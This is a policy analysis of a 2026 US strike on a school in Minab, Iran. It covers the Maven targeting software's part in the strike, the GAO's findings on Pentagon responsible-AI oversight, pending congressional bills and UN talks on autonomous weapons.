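The Army has meanwhile completed an investigation of a different attack from the same weekend, an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, which officers presented to the soldiers' families in mid-November. That report isn't public either, but the briefing suggests that the military can present findings to families within nine months of an attack.

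### What is known about AI's part

On the public evidence, AI did not originally identify the school as a possible target. US records had listed the site as a military compound for years, and staff loaded it into Maven with that classification, along with other possible targets. Officials told Bloomberg that it then "emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Their account does not make clear whether an algorithm ranked it highly or people chose it from a list displayed by the software.

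Officials involved in the investigation allege that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old information or inconsistencies in a target's file, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

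Both sides could be right, because a platform can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not unusual. "Over-reliance on AI" may also be misleading, since staff could make the same mistake with an ordinary database if its tidy screen led them to assume someone had checked the dates.

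The allegation deserves some weight because it comes from people with direct knowledge of the investigation. But they are anonymous, and outsiders can't compare their summary with the report. Former officials have separately blamed human analysts for the strike. That is consistent with the Bloomberg account, because relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. Better training or a clearer display could prevent that error.

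After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is a reasonable fix and suggests that software could have helped save the school. Users' trust would also be more justified, but only if someone measures how many bad files the new check misses.

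### How old data can pass through any process

In May 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Checks against military databases should have prevented the mistake, but the databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996.

The Minab file could have passed through a process without AI in the same way. In such a process, an analyst takes the coordinates and the label "IRGC facility" from the database. A second analyst checks them against the same database and finds a match. Staff look for the site on the no-strike list, which would include it only if someone had recognised it as a school. A weapons specialist estimates the harm to civilians near a naval facility, a lawyer reviews a file that describes a lawful target, and the commander approves it.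 All these checks depend on the same wrong label.

Software can make this worse by moving the file through those stages so quickly that nobody looks at a recent photograph. Officials said the White House's demand for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalising targets. Combining more than 150 data inputs on one screen may also give an old label more credibility than it deserves, especially if the 2019 note, one of the few relevant sources, is in a system that isn't connected.

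Software that compares old and new images could also have picked out the fence, and a simple rule could block any target whose file nobody had reviewed for two years. Such a rule needs no AI, but it requires a reliable date on every record and a commander willing to lose some targets from the list.

### Why a strike total says nothing about the error rate

The total of 13,000 targets struck doesn't show whether the US campaign was careful or careless. US forces would have struck 130 wrong targets at an error rate of 1 percent, and 13 at a rate of 0.1 percent.

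The known mistakes give only a minimum count of wrong targets. The UN mission examined two strikes, the one on Minab and another the same day on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, which it also called indiscriminate. AP reports that the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians. Central Command said in March that it had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. Even if both were American mistakes, a count of two wrong targets out of 13,000 could leave out others, because investigators who hear about a strike on a school full of children may never hear about one on a farmer driving a truck on an empty road.

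"Error" also needs a definition. At Minab, the missiles apparently hit the coordinates they were given, which were for the wrong target. In other cases a missile misses a valid target, or hits it and kills people nearby whose presence planners had expected. Such expected deaths may be lawful and aren't targeting errors, so the number of wrong targets can't be worked out directly from the number of civilians killed.

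There is also no total for civilian harm in the war; AP reported in September that there was no final casualty count. Each available method of counting has a weakness. Official tolls come from a government with an interest in the result. Photographs and lists of names can be checked one by one, but they leave out victims whose families nobody reached. Satellite images and geolocated video, which CNN used for Minab, can show which building was hit and sometimes which weapon hit it, but they rarely show how many people were inside.

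A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. Suppose independent investigators picked 300 of the 13,000 targets at random, examined each one fully and found no wrong targets. They could then say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate was below about 1 percent, or about 130 targets. They would also need a comparable sample of targets that staff had developed without AI to learn whether AI had raised or lowered the error rate.

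### The offices meant to prevent civilian harm

Some of this work was supposed to happen inside the Pentagon. Before a strike, civilian-harm specialists map the schools, clinics and homes around a target, assess who is likely to be there and propose less dangerous options, such as a smaller weapon or a different hour. Afterwards, staff gather reports of harm from sensors, journalists and aid groups, and commanders decide which cases need a full investigation. The findings should then change the next round of targeting. In the Minab case, that would mean correcting the database entry and searching for other military sites that had changed use since their last review.

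The Biden administration expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians the military had misidentified. In 2022 Congress created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to NPR, cited in The Week. This appears to be the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law that December to collect lessons and give commands expert help.

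NPR reported that Hegseth "dramatically" downgraded the office soon after he took over the Pentagon. Staffing across several civilian-harm teams fell by about 90 percent to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. In September, Republican Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. It alleges that Hegseth also sought to repeal civilian-protection requirements set by Congress and removed the most senior military lawyers. These accusations come from a political opponent, though the staffing figures support part of them.

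No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. With a month to prepare and 10-hour days, one specialist could have spent about 18 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and a team of 10 could have spent about three hours on each.

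A review might not have saved the school, because a specialist who relied on the same database could have accepted the same label. But mapping a target's civilian surroundings means looking at what is there now, and the soccer pitch was visible on commercial satellite images. Of the checks missing at Minab, this one seems the most likely to have worked.

In public, the Pentagon has mostly defended its intentions and procedures. Hegseth said the United States had "attempted in every way possible to avoid civilian casualties" and never targets civilians, which doesn't address the charge that it failed to check. Cooper testified that Central Command was working to reduce civilian harm more effectively, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies. A defender of the cuts could add that commanders, analysts and lawyers all have a legal duty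 to protect civilians, so a separate office may duplicate their work or let them treat the duty as someone else's job. But the people left with that duty did not catch the error at Minab, which weakens this argument.

### The records an investigator would need

To establish what AI contributed to a strike, an investigator has to reconstruct what the software displayed and what people did with it. Each of these records would settle a question about Minab:

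| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Version of each model and ranking rule in use | Did any AI model assess the site, and did testers know of a fault in that version? |
| Dates of the images, the database entry and its last review | How old was the evidence, and did the screen show its age? |
| The recommendation, with any score and reasons | Did software rank the school highly, or did people put it on the list? |
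| Each reviewer's actions, with times | Did anyone open a recent image, and how long did they spend on the file? |
| Legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm | What did the lawyer know about the site, and how many people did planners expect there? |
| The no-strike list as it stood that day | Was the school on it? |
| Times of each launch and damage assessment | Did anyone look at the site between missiles? |

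The last question matters because early reports described two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If those reports are right, there may have been time to notice children and parents at the site before the second strike.

The military has to save these records when it makes the decision, because the software keeps changing. Palantir has already altered Maven since February. With a copy of the February version, an investigator could rerun the Minab file, first as it was and then with the 2019 note and the December 2025 image added. If the site dropped off the recommended list the second time, connecting the missing data might have been enough to prevent the strike. If it stayed on, the software would have recommended a school even with evidence that it was one, and the investigator would need to find out whether anyone who reviewed the file had seen that evidence.

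## Checking compliance: auditors, inspectors and Congress

Investigators can use records like these only if someone with the authority to demand them does. The Pentagon's inspector general, GAO and Congress all have some of that authority. Congress can also pass laws and withhold money, but GAO can only make recommendations, report publicly whether officials have acted on them and ask Congress to step in.

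Most of this work looks at management, such as whether a programme has a responsible official, a written requirement and a plan for monitoring.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a study of whether the Pentagon follows its own Responsible AI guidance. It surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one specific use of AI. GAO says these uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

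Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists the ten: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. NGA produces Maven's vision models, and the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly supplied the outdated information behind the Minab strike. But the list omits the CDAO, which runs MSS, and Central Command, which used MSS against Iran. Even if all ten had answered well, readers would have learned little about how those two handle MSS.

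EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
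| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities, such as reviews | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The answer about requirements is the most worrying. A requirement is a condition that the buyer writes down and a tester can check. If the requirements for a target-recognition tool don't mention reliability, the tool can meet all of them and still mark farm trucks as targets. A less worrying possibility is that engineers may have written a strict limit on false alarms as an ordinary performance requirement, and nobody connected it with the tenets.

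The three officials who didn't know about monitoring may also have had an innocent reason. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An office still building a prototype may not have planned for its use in the field. Still, building in the logging that monitoring needs is cheaper at that stage than adding it later.

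Six of the ten offices had identified risks, which shows they had at least looked, since every system used in war has some. The four that had identified none deserve more questions. They may have had simple tools or early prototypes, or they may not have checked.

Some components described obstacles that matter directly for targeting. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where much of the military's targeting takes place. The Air Force told GAO that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. If a supplier won't disclose its training data, an official can't check whether the model was trained on the right kind of terrain.

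### What ten of 378 projects can show

GAO surveyed ten AI use cases, fewer than 3 percent of the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher. GAO warns that its ten cases can't show how common any problem is across the department.

Even a random sample of ten would have left a wide margin of error. If four of ten randomly chosen projects had no matching requirements, the share across the whole department could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or about 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. To get within 10 percentage points of the true figure, GAO would need a random sample of about 75.

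Even a small survey could refute a claim by the Pentagon that every AI project had requirements based on the tenets, because four counterexamples would be enough. The survey also shows which problems to look for elsewhere, such as the missing tools on classified networks. For software that helps choose targets, examining every project would make more sense than sampling, because there are probably far fewer of them and mistakes in them do more harm.

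The survey also predates Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy by months. GAO ran it from 12 June to 14 August 2025, although it updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026. KJZZ and others report the officials' answers alongside Hegseth's push for speed, but the survey doesn't measure how that push affected safeguards. Safeguards may have weakened since, or some of the early projects may have matured and added the missing requirements.

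### The office that is supposed to help

The CDAO writes the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance and provides tools, while the armed services and agencies carry out the work in their own projects. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division does most of the central work. Officials told GAO that the division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". Both tasks are legitimate, but a small staff under pressure to move quickly will find it easier to show progress on the second.

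A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of them, or one for every 126 reported use cases. The division doesn't have to review each project, since the components do that, but three people can't give much help to hundreds of teams. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its transfer to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

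The department has also been slow to carry out its 2022 implementation plan. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). This count gives every effort equal weight. One of the first that the department finished was having each component name or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is useful but much easier than building a way to monitor models in the field. To judge how serious the backlog is, Congress would need to know which 29 efforts remain and which of them affect targeting.

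The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risks. Writing a toolkit that hundreds of people can use may have been a better use of such a small team's time than holding meetings.

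Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems that working together could have eased. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own governance system. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cites inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as an example of what the council should resolve. In targeting, two commands using the same vision model might disagree about whether new imagery requires a retest.

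GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed that the Pentagon had implemented neither by 22 October, and no later action is publicly known.

The charter should be easy to produce because it is short. Staffing will show more about the Pentagon's priorities. The department agreed to address the division's needs after its own officials said they probably wouldn't fill the posts, so its agreement doesn't guarantee that it will hire anyone. It could also cut the number of authorised posts to three, which would remove the vacancies without adding capacity.

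### Recommendations that remain open

The new recommendations join several older ones on the same subjects.

| GAO report | Recommendation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Define the roles of the organisations that work together on AI | Open; the Pentagon expects to finish by April 2027 |
| December 2023 | Make someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce | Open; the Pentagon had planned to finish by March 2027 |
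| December 2023 | Set a timeline for doing so | Open; the Pentagon had planned to label the relevant jobs in its records by September 2026 |
| December 2023 | Make the department's personnel plans consistent on AI | Partly addressed |

The recommendation on roles shows how reorganisation can delay a task the Pentagon has agreed to do. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter for the CDAO within weeks, followed by a directive on everyone else's duties. They issued the charter in November, but the directive hadn't appeared by August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the CDAO and ordered changes to its charter. If officials meet their latest date, GAO will have waited about five years for the Pentagon to define these roles. In May 2025 Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House, said the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

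GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify which of its people work on AI or which jobs need AI skills. Without that information, the department can't tell whether a command that relies on MSS has anyone who could recognise a failing model. The Pentagon sent GAO a plan in August 2024 and said it needed more money to carry out part of it. By September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the recommendations on roles and on the workforce.

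GAO has also found gaps in how the Pentagon buys AI and connects its systems. USNI News' *GAO Report on DOD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023) carries a June 2023 report that found the Pentagon needed department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no overall framework for guiding investment in its joint command network or tracking progress towards it. MSS is now supposed to be the cornerstone of that network. In a 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its officials to collect lessons from such purchases. A buyer could then learn, for example, that a supplier's updates had broken another office's assistants.

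The Pentagon acts on many recommendations. GAO has closed six of the seven it made in 2022, including those on AI strategy, performance measures and common terms. But GAO often closes a recommendation because the Pentagon has produced a document. It closed the one on performance measures because a 2023 strategy and later guidance set out goals and a process for measuring them, which doesn't show that the goals were met. The Secretary can also replace a strategy after GAO has closed the recommendation, and Hegseth issued a new one in January 2026.

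### The senators' letter

On 21 September 2026, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Senate Democrats on intelligence, armed services and defence spending, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine two incidents, and wanted more of the findings made public.

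The first incident is the Minab strike. The senators wrote that an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in that strike. The second is an interdiction (an operation to stop or intercept something) that the military called off. Special Operations Command Pacific had allegedly distributed intelligence containing false information generated by AI. The senators warned that such intelligence might prompt action against "a nuclear-armed adversary".

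Their letter relies on press reports, and the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened in either case. They also cited public reports that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", but two disputed incidents are weak evidence for "repeatedly". At Minab, the public evidence points to an old label in a database that Maven displayed, which is a different fault from a language model inventing a fact. An inspector general should distinguish the two because they need different remedies. Old labels call for better data and a check on its age, and invented facts call for a way to trace every statement to its source.

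The interdiction could be especially informative. If the military called off the operation because somebody noticed the error, investigators could find out who noticed, how late, and what evidence they used. Near misses are often easier to study than disasters, since nobody has died and officers have less reason to protect themselves.

The senators' letter isn't binding, and because they belong to the minority party, they can't issue a committee subpoena on their own. The inspector general has stronger powers, including access to classified records. But under the Inspector General Act, the Secretary may stop an inquiry that needs access to operational plans or intelligence matters if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must then receive notice, so lawmakers would know if Hegseth openly blocked an inquiry. They would find it harder to detect an office that answers slowly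 or hands over incomplete logs.

### What pending bills would require, and how anyone would detect a breach

Members of both parties have proposed binding rules. A rule has little effect if breaking it leaves no evidence, or if only the people who broke it can see the evidence. The table applies this test to the duty to report waivers, which is already law, and to three proposals.

| Measure | What it requires | How a breach could come to light | Main weakness |
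|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act (law) | Notice to Congress within 30 days of a waiver of the autonomous weapons directive | An auditor compares fielded weapons with approvals and notices | Congress can't see a waiver nobody reports |
| Coons and Reed's Senate bill | Review and verification of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | An auditor looks for systems in use without a completed review | It needs a full inventory, and the current count is incomplete |
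| Schiff's Senate bill | Design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Independent tests show that a weapon doesn't meet them | It may not reach software that only recommends targets |
| The July House bill on targeting | Checking AI-generated targets against a non-AI source | An inspector samples target records and looks for the second source | A record can name a source that nobody examined |

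The House bill on targeting would be the most relevant to MSS and possibly the easiest to check, because it would apply to each target. An inspector could pick a few hundred approved targets at random and count the files that lack a non-AI source. The check would take weeks instead of years and wouldn't depend on what a programme office said about itself. But it would only work if commands kept the files, so the law would be much weaker if it didn't require them to.

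Coons and Reed's broader bill depends on knowing which AI tools the Pentagon has. GAO examined the department's first AI inventory in 2022 and found that it excluded classified activities. Officials said later stages would address this, but the department still described its February 2026 total as incomplete. If an office never lists a tool that a targeting cell built for itself in Maven, a reviewer working from the inventory won't know to ask about it.

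Congress often puts such measures into the annual defence authorisation bill, because that bill normally passes and many separate bills don't. An AI provision in the bill for fiscal year 2027 binds the Pentagon only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass and the president signs. Negotiators can drop a requirement in one chamber's version when they combine the two.

Committees can also write instructions into the reports that accompany a bill. These usually lack the force of law, but one in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 bill prompted GAO's study of Responsible AI. Lawmakers could ask GAO in the same way for a study of MSS itself, with a sample of target records and error rates, without first agreeing on what the military may do with AI.

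### Secrecy, delay and self-reporting

Classification restricts the public more than it restricts auditors. GAO staff with clearances can read secret files. GAO's 2022 report was the public version of a sensitive one issued a month earlier, and the Pentagon decided which information was too sensitive to include. A member of Congress may know that a model performs badly in snow and be unable to say so in a public hearing. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to point out when auditors have asked the wrong question.

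Audit delays are a bigger problem for software than for ships or aircraft. GAO worked on its Responsible AI study from September 2024 to October 2026, and 14 months passed between the end of the survey and publication. During those months Hegseth issued his strategy, and the Pentagon made MSS a program of record and used it in a war. Under the 30-day rule for new models, a project could have replaced its language model several times. An audit can still find lasting faults, such as a missing owner or an unfilled post, but it is a poor way to catch a bad update.

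Much of the evidence also comes from the people under examination. Seven officials told GAO that they expected someone to monitor their systems' outputs, but that doesn't show that anyone regularly does. The count of unfinished efforts comes from the CDAO's own records. These answers may still be accurate, and officials who admit that four projects lack matching requirements have little to gain by lying. But officials have more reason to exaggerate safeguards than to invent gaps, so their favourable answers need more checking.

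Some checks could run continuously. The Maven Smart System could automatically send an inspector general the version of every model in use, the number of targets approved and a random sample of decision records. The inspector could notice within weeks that a command had doubled its approvals while cutting its review time, and investigate while people still remembered the reasons. Congress could receive the totals each quarter.

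### Whether more checks slow useful systems

Hegseth thinks the Pentagon already has too much process. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he said it was unacceptable that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". A new charter and a regular council meeting could easily add to those cycles. If every project needed approval from a division with three employees, a tool that helps analysts spot civilians could be delayed for months.

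GAO recommended a charter and enough staff rather than an approval of that kind. It argued that the Pentagon needs the charter and the staff to field AI quickly. The argument comes from the department's own 2022 plan, which states that responsible practice builds trust and that people adopt a system faster when they trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", which implies that finding out where a model fails is part of making it useful.

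The problems that four components had while the council wasn't meeting are some evidence for GAO's position. An Air Force team loses time if it has to work out its own rules because it can't learn from the Navy. If the reports are right, the interdiction that the military aborted because of a false statement would be another example.

But GAO's claim that trust speeds adoption is weaker for MSS. The system spread quickly even though the Pentagon published no accuracy figures and the Responsible AI Division was mostly unstaffed. Soldiers adopted it because it saved them work or their commanders told them to. Distrust doesn't seem to limit the spread of MSS, so a commander who cares only about speed may see little reason to pay for more safeguards. The stronger reason for safeguards is that people may trust a widely used system more than its performance justifies.

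The department could test which side is right by comparing projects that had testable requirements from the start with similar projects that didn't, and measuring the time from the first prototype to reliable use in the field. That time should include the weeks spent on reviews and the weeks lost to rework, withdrawn models and failed operations. If projects with early requirements still took longer, Hegseth would have a good case for cutting some of the steps. GAO's survey recorded which of its ten projects had such requirements in 2025, so the department could begin with little effort by following those ten, although they are too few to settle the question.

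## Negotiating international limits while systems are fielded

Auditors and Congress can limit the Pentagon's use of AI, but limiting Russia's or China's would take an international agreement. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons or targeting software. The talks most likely to produce one are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and their latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties agreed to spend up to two more years writing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

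Governments have also discussed military AI elsewhere, with different aims.

| Forum or text | What it asks of states | Legally binding? | Does it reach software like MSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks | Prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest | Undecided | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Work towards an instrument, hold discussions, keep human control over nuclear command | No | The one on military AI does |
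| REAIM summits | Follow principles on responsibility, testing and training | No | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration | Review, test and supervise military AI, and be able to switch it off | No | Yes |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |

Of these, only the CCW talks are working on a text that could become binding, and that text would probably leave out MSS.

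### The Geneva talks

The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs, through separate protocols. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts first met in 2017. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in November 2023 the parties told this group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore write parts of an agreement without first deciding whether it would be a treaty.

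The group agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text wasn't public at that point. The group's earlier public drafts defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that could identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks.

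Those drafts followed the two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in line with the law of war. They could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. For example, a drone that attacks anything warm in a crowded town would be prohibited, while one that hunts military radars over empty desert for 30 minutes could be lawful within limits.

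The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a broader ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This would prohibit, for example, a drone that can reliably recognise enemy soldiers and attacks them in the desert, even 50 kilometres from the nearest village. A ban limited to weapons that can't comply with existing law might allow that drone.

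This is a central disagreement about what a treaty should contain. If the prohibited group contains only weapons that are already illegal, the treaty adds clarity but few new limits. Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, president of the November conference, said the next two years would clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). That wording better fits banning only weapons that are already illegal, though it doesn't rule out the ICRC's approach.

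### The November conference and the consensus rule

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the conference proposing formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

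Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference instead told the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) takes this wording from the Guardian. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Even if they recommend that it should, the parties would still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, and each would then decide whether to join.

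News reports disagreed about the outcome. Bot Mutiny called it a collapse, while Thoeni called it a significant achievement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The attempt to start treaty negotiations failed, but the parties have now asked the experts for an instrument, having previously asked only for elements of one.

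CCW decisions require consensus, so one state's objection can block a text. Human Rights Watch complains that a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used this rule to stop treaty proposals. A new protocol would bind only the states that join it, yet Russia can prevent other countries from adopting one. It has a reason to do so, because a protocol with 100 members would make Russia's own weapons harder to defend politically, even if Russia never joined.

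Supporters could leave the CCW and adopt a treaty by majority vote. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider this. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

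A treaty without the main military powers can still make a weapon less acceptable and discourage companies from making it, but it wouldn't directly limit the countries whose programmes worry its supporters most. The consensus rule keeps those countries in the talks and also lets them weaken or block any agreement.

In 1995 the CCW's parties succeeded in banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had fielded them widely. But many commanders now think they need AI to win a war, and few thought that about blinding lasers.

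### Whether a treaty would reach the Maven Smart System

Under the definition in the earlier drafts, MSS would almost certainly fall outside, because a person chooses each target and orders the strike.

The definition would be harder to apply if people approved targets in bulk. Suppose MSS proposes 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list with one click after reading 10 of the files. Because a person has intervened, the software and missiles together would probably still not count as autonomous, even though nobody has judged the other 190 targets. A treaty could define intervention as a separate decision on each target by someone who has examined the evidence. Military powers would probably resist this because it could also limit ordinary planned bombing.

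The drafts' most useful safeguards include human judgement suited to the circumstances and measures against automation bias. Both matter for MSS, but these safeguards too apply only to weapons that meet the definition. A country could therefore sign a strong treaty on autonomous weapons and still let software nominate thousands of targets a day for hurried approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves a similar gap.

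Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, raised this issue a few days before the conference, asking what an instrument on autonomous weapons would mean for algorithmic warfare more broadly. There are other forums for addressing it. In June 2026 the UN held its first exchange on military AI in general, over three days in Geneva. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, lists military targeting among the exchange's subjects. UNODA, the UN disarmament office that organised the exchange, had to send the General Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary, not a draft agreement.

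The ICRC has also addressed decision-support tools separately from autonomous weapons. It argues that these tools should help the people who make decisions about force and must not replace their legal judgement, and it has warned that speed and automation bias can weaken that judgement. For MSS, this would mean that an officer must be able to question the label on a target and have time to look at other evidence. Because the position is closer to a set of conditions on use than to a ban, states could adopt it for MSS without giving up the software, but other governments would find it difficult to check compliance from outside.

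### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes on them show which states support an idea. The United States changed sides on two subjects between 2024 and 2025.

| Subject | Year | Votes for, against and abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 166–3–15 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026, in committee | 163 for | Not confirmed |
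| Military AI | 2024 | 159–2–5 | For |
| Military AI | 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 (first resolution) | 118–9–44 | Against |

The 2024 and 2025 figures are from the full Assembly, which usually votes in November or December on texts that its First Committee has already approved. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports 161 committee votes for the resolution on autonomous weapons. The committee count then fell to 156 in 2025 and rose to 163 in October 2026. Support has therefore stayed high, and few other countries followed the US change.

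The Assembly's resolutions have also become more direct. In 2024 the Assembly created a new UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons. In 2025 it asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the October 2026 resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A month later, the Geneva conference would not accept the word "negotiate".

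The gap between 163 votes in New York and about 100 supporters in Geneva may partly reflect membership, since at least 65 UN members are not parties to the CCW. A government can also vote for a nonbinding resolution but hesitate over a treaty that would restrict its own army. The vote in New York is probably an upper limit on how many states would join a binding treaty soon.

The 2025 resolution on military AI called for much less, mainly arranging the informal exchange held the following June. The United States still voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. In its explanation of the vote, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States warned of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would place American forces under central control.

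That description seems exaggerated for a three-day meeting. The US concern about where such meetings lead is more reasonable, because the CCW process also began with informal discussions and now has a mandate to write an instrument. But reaching that mandate took 12 years, and the United States could object at every stage.

### The summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the military AI resolution, also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and produce voluntary documents.

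About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that covered decision-support systems as well as weapons. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The document's principles dealt with human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

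The documents became more specific, which gave each government more text to object to, so the declining number doesn't necessarily mean that countries care less about the subject. The absence of both leading AI powers is more damaging, because smaller countries can share good methods with one another but have little of the software that the principles are supposed to improve.

The United States had used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A revised version followed in November 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to:

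- conduct legal reviews of military AI where the law requires them, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences
- train users to understand a system's limits and to avoid automation bias
- give each system a defined use and test it for that use throughout its life
- keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off

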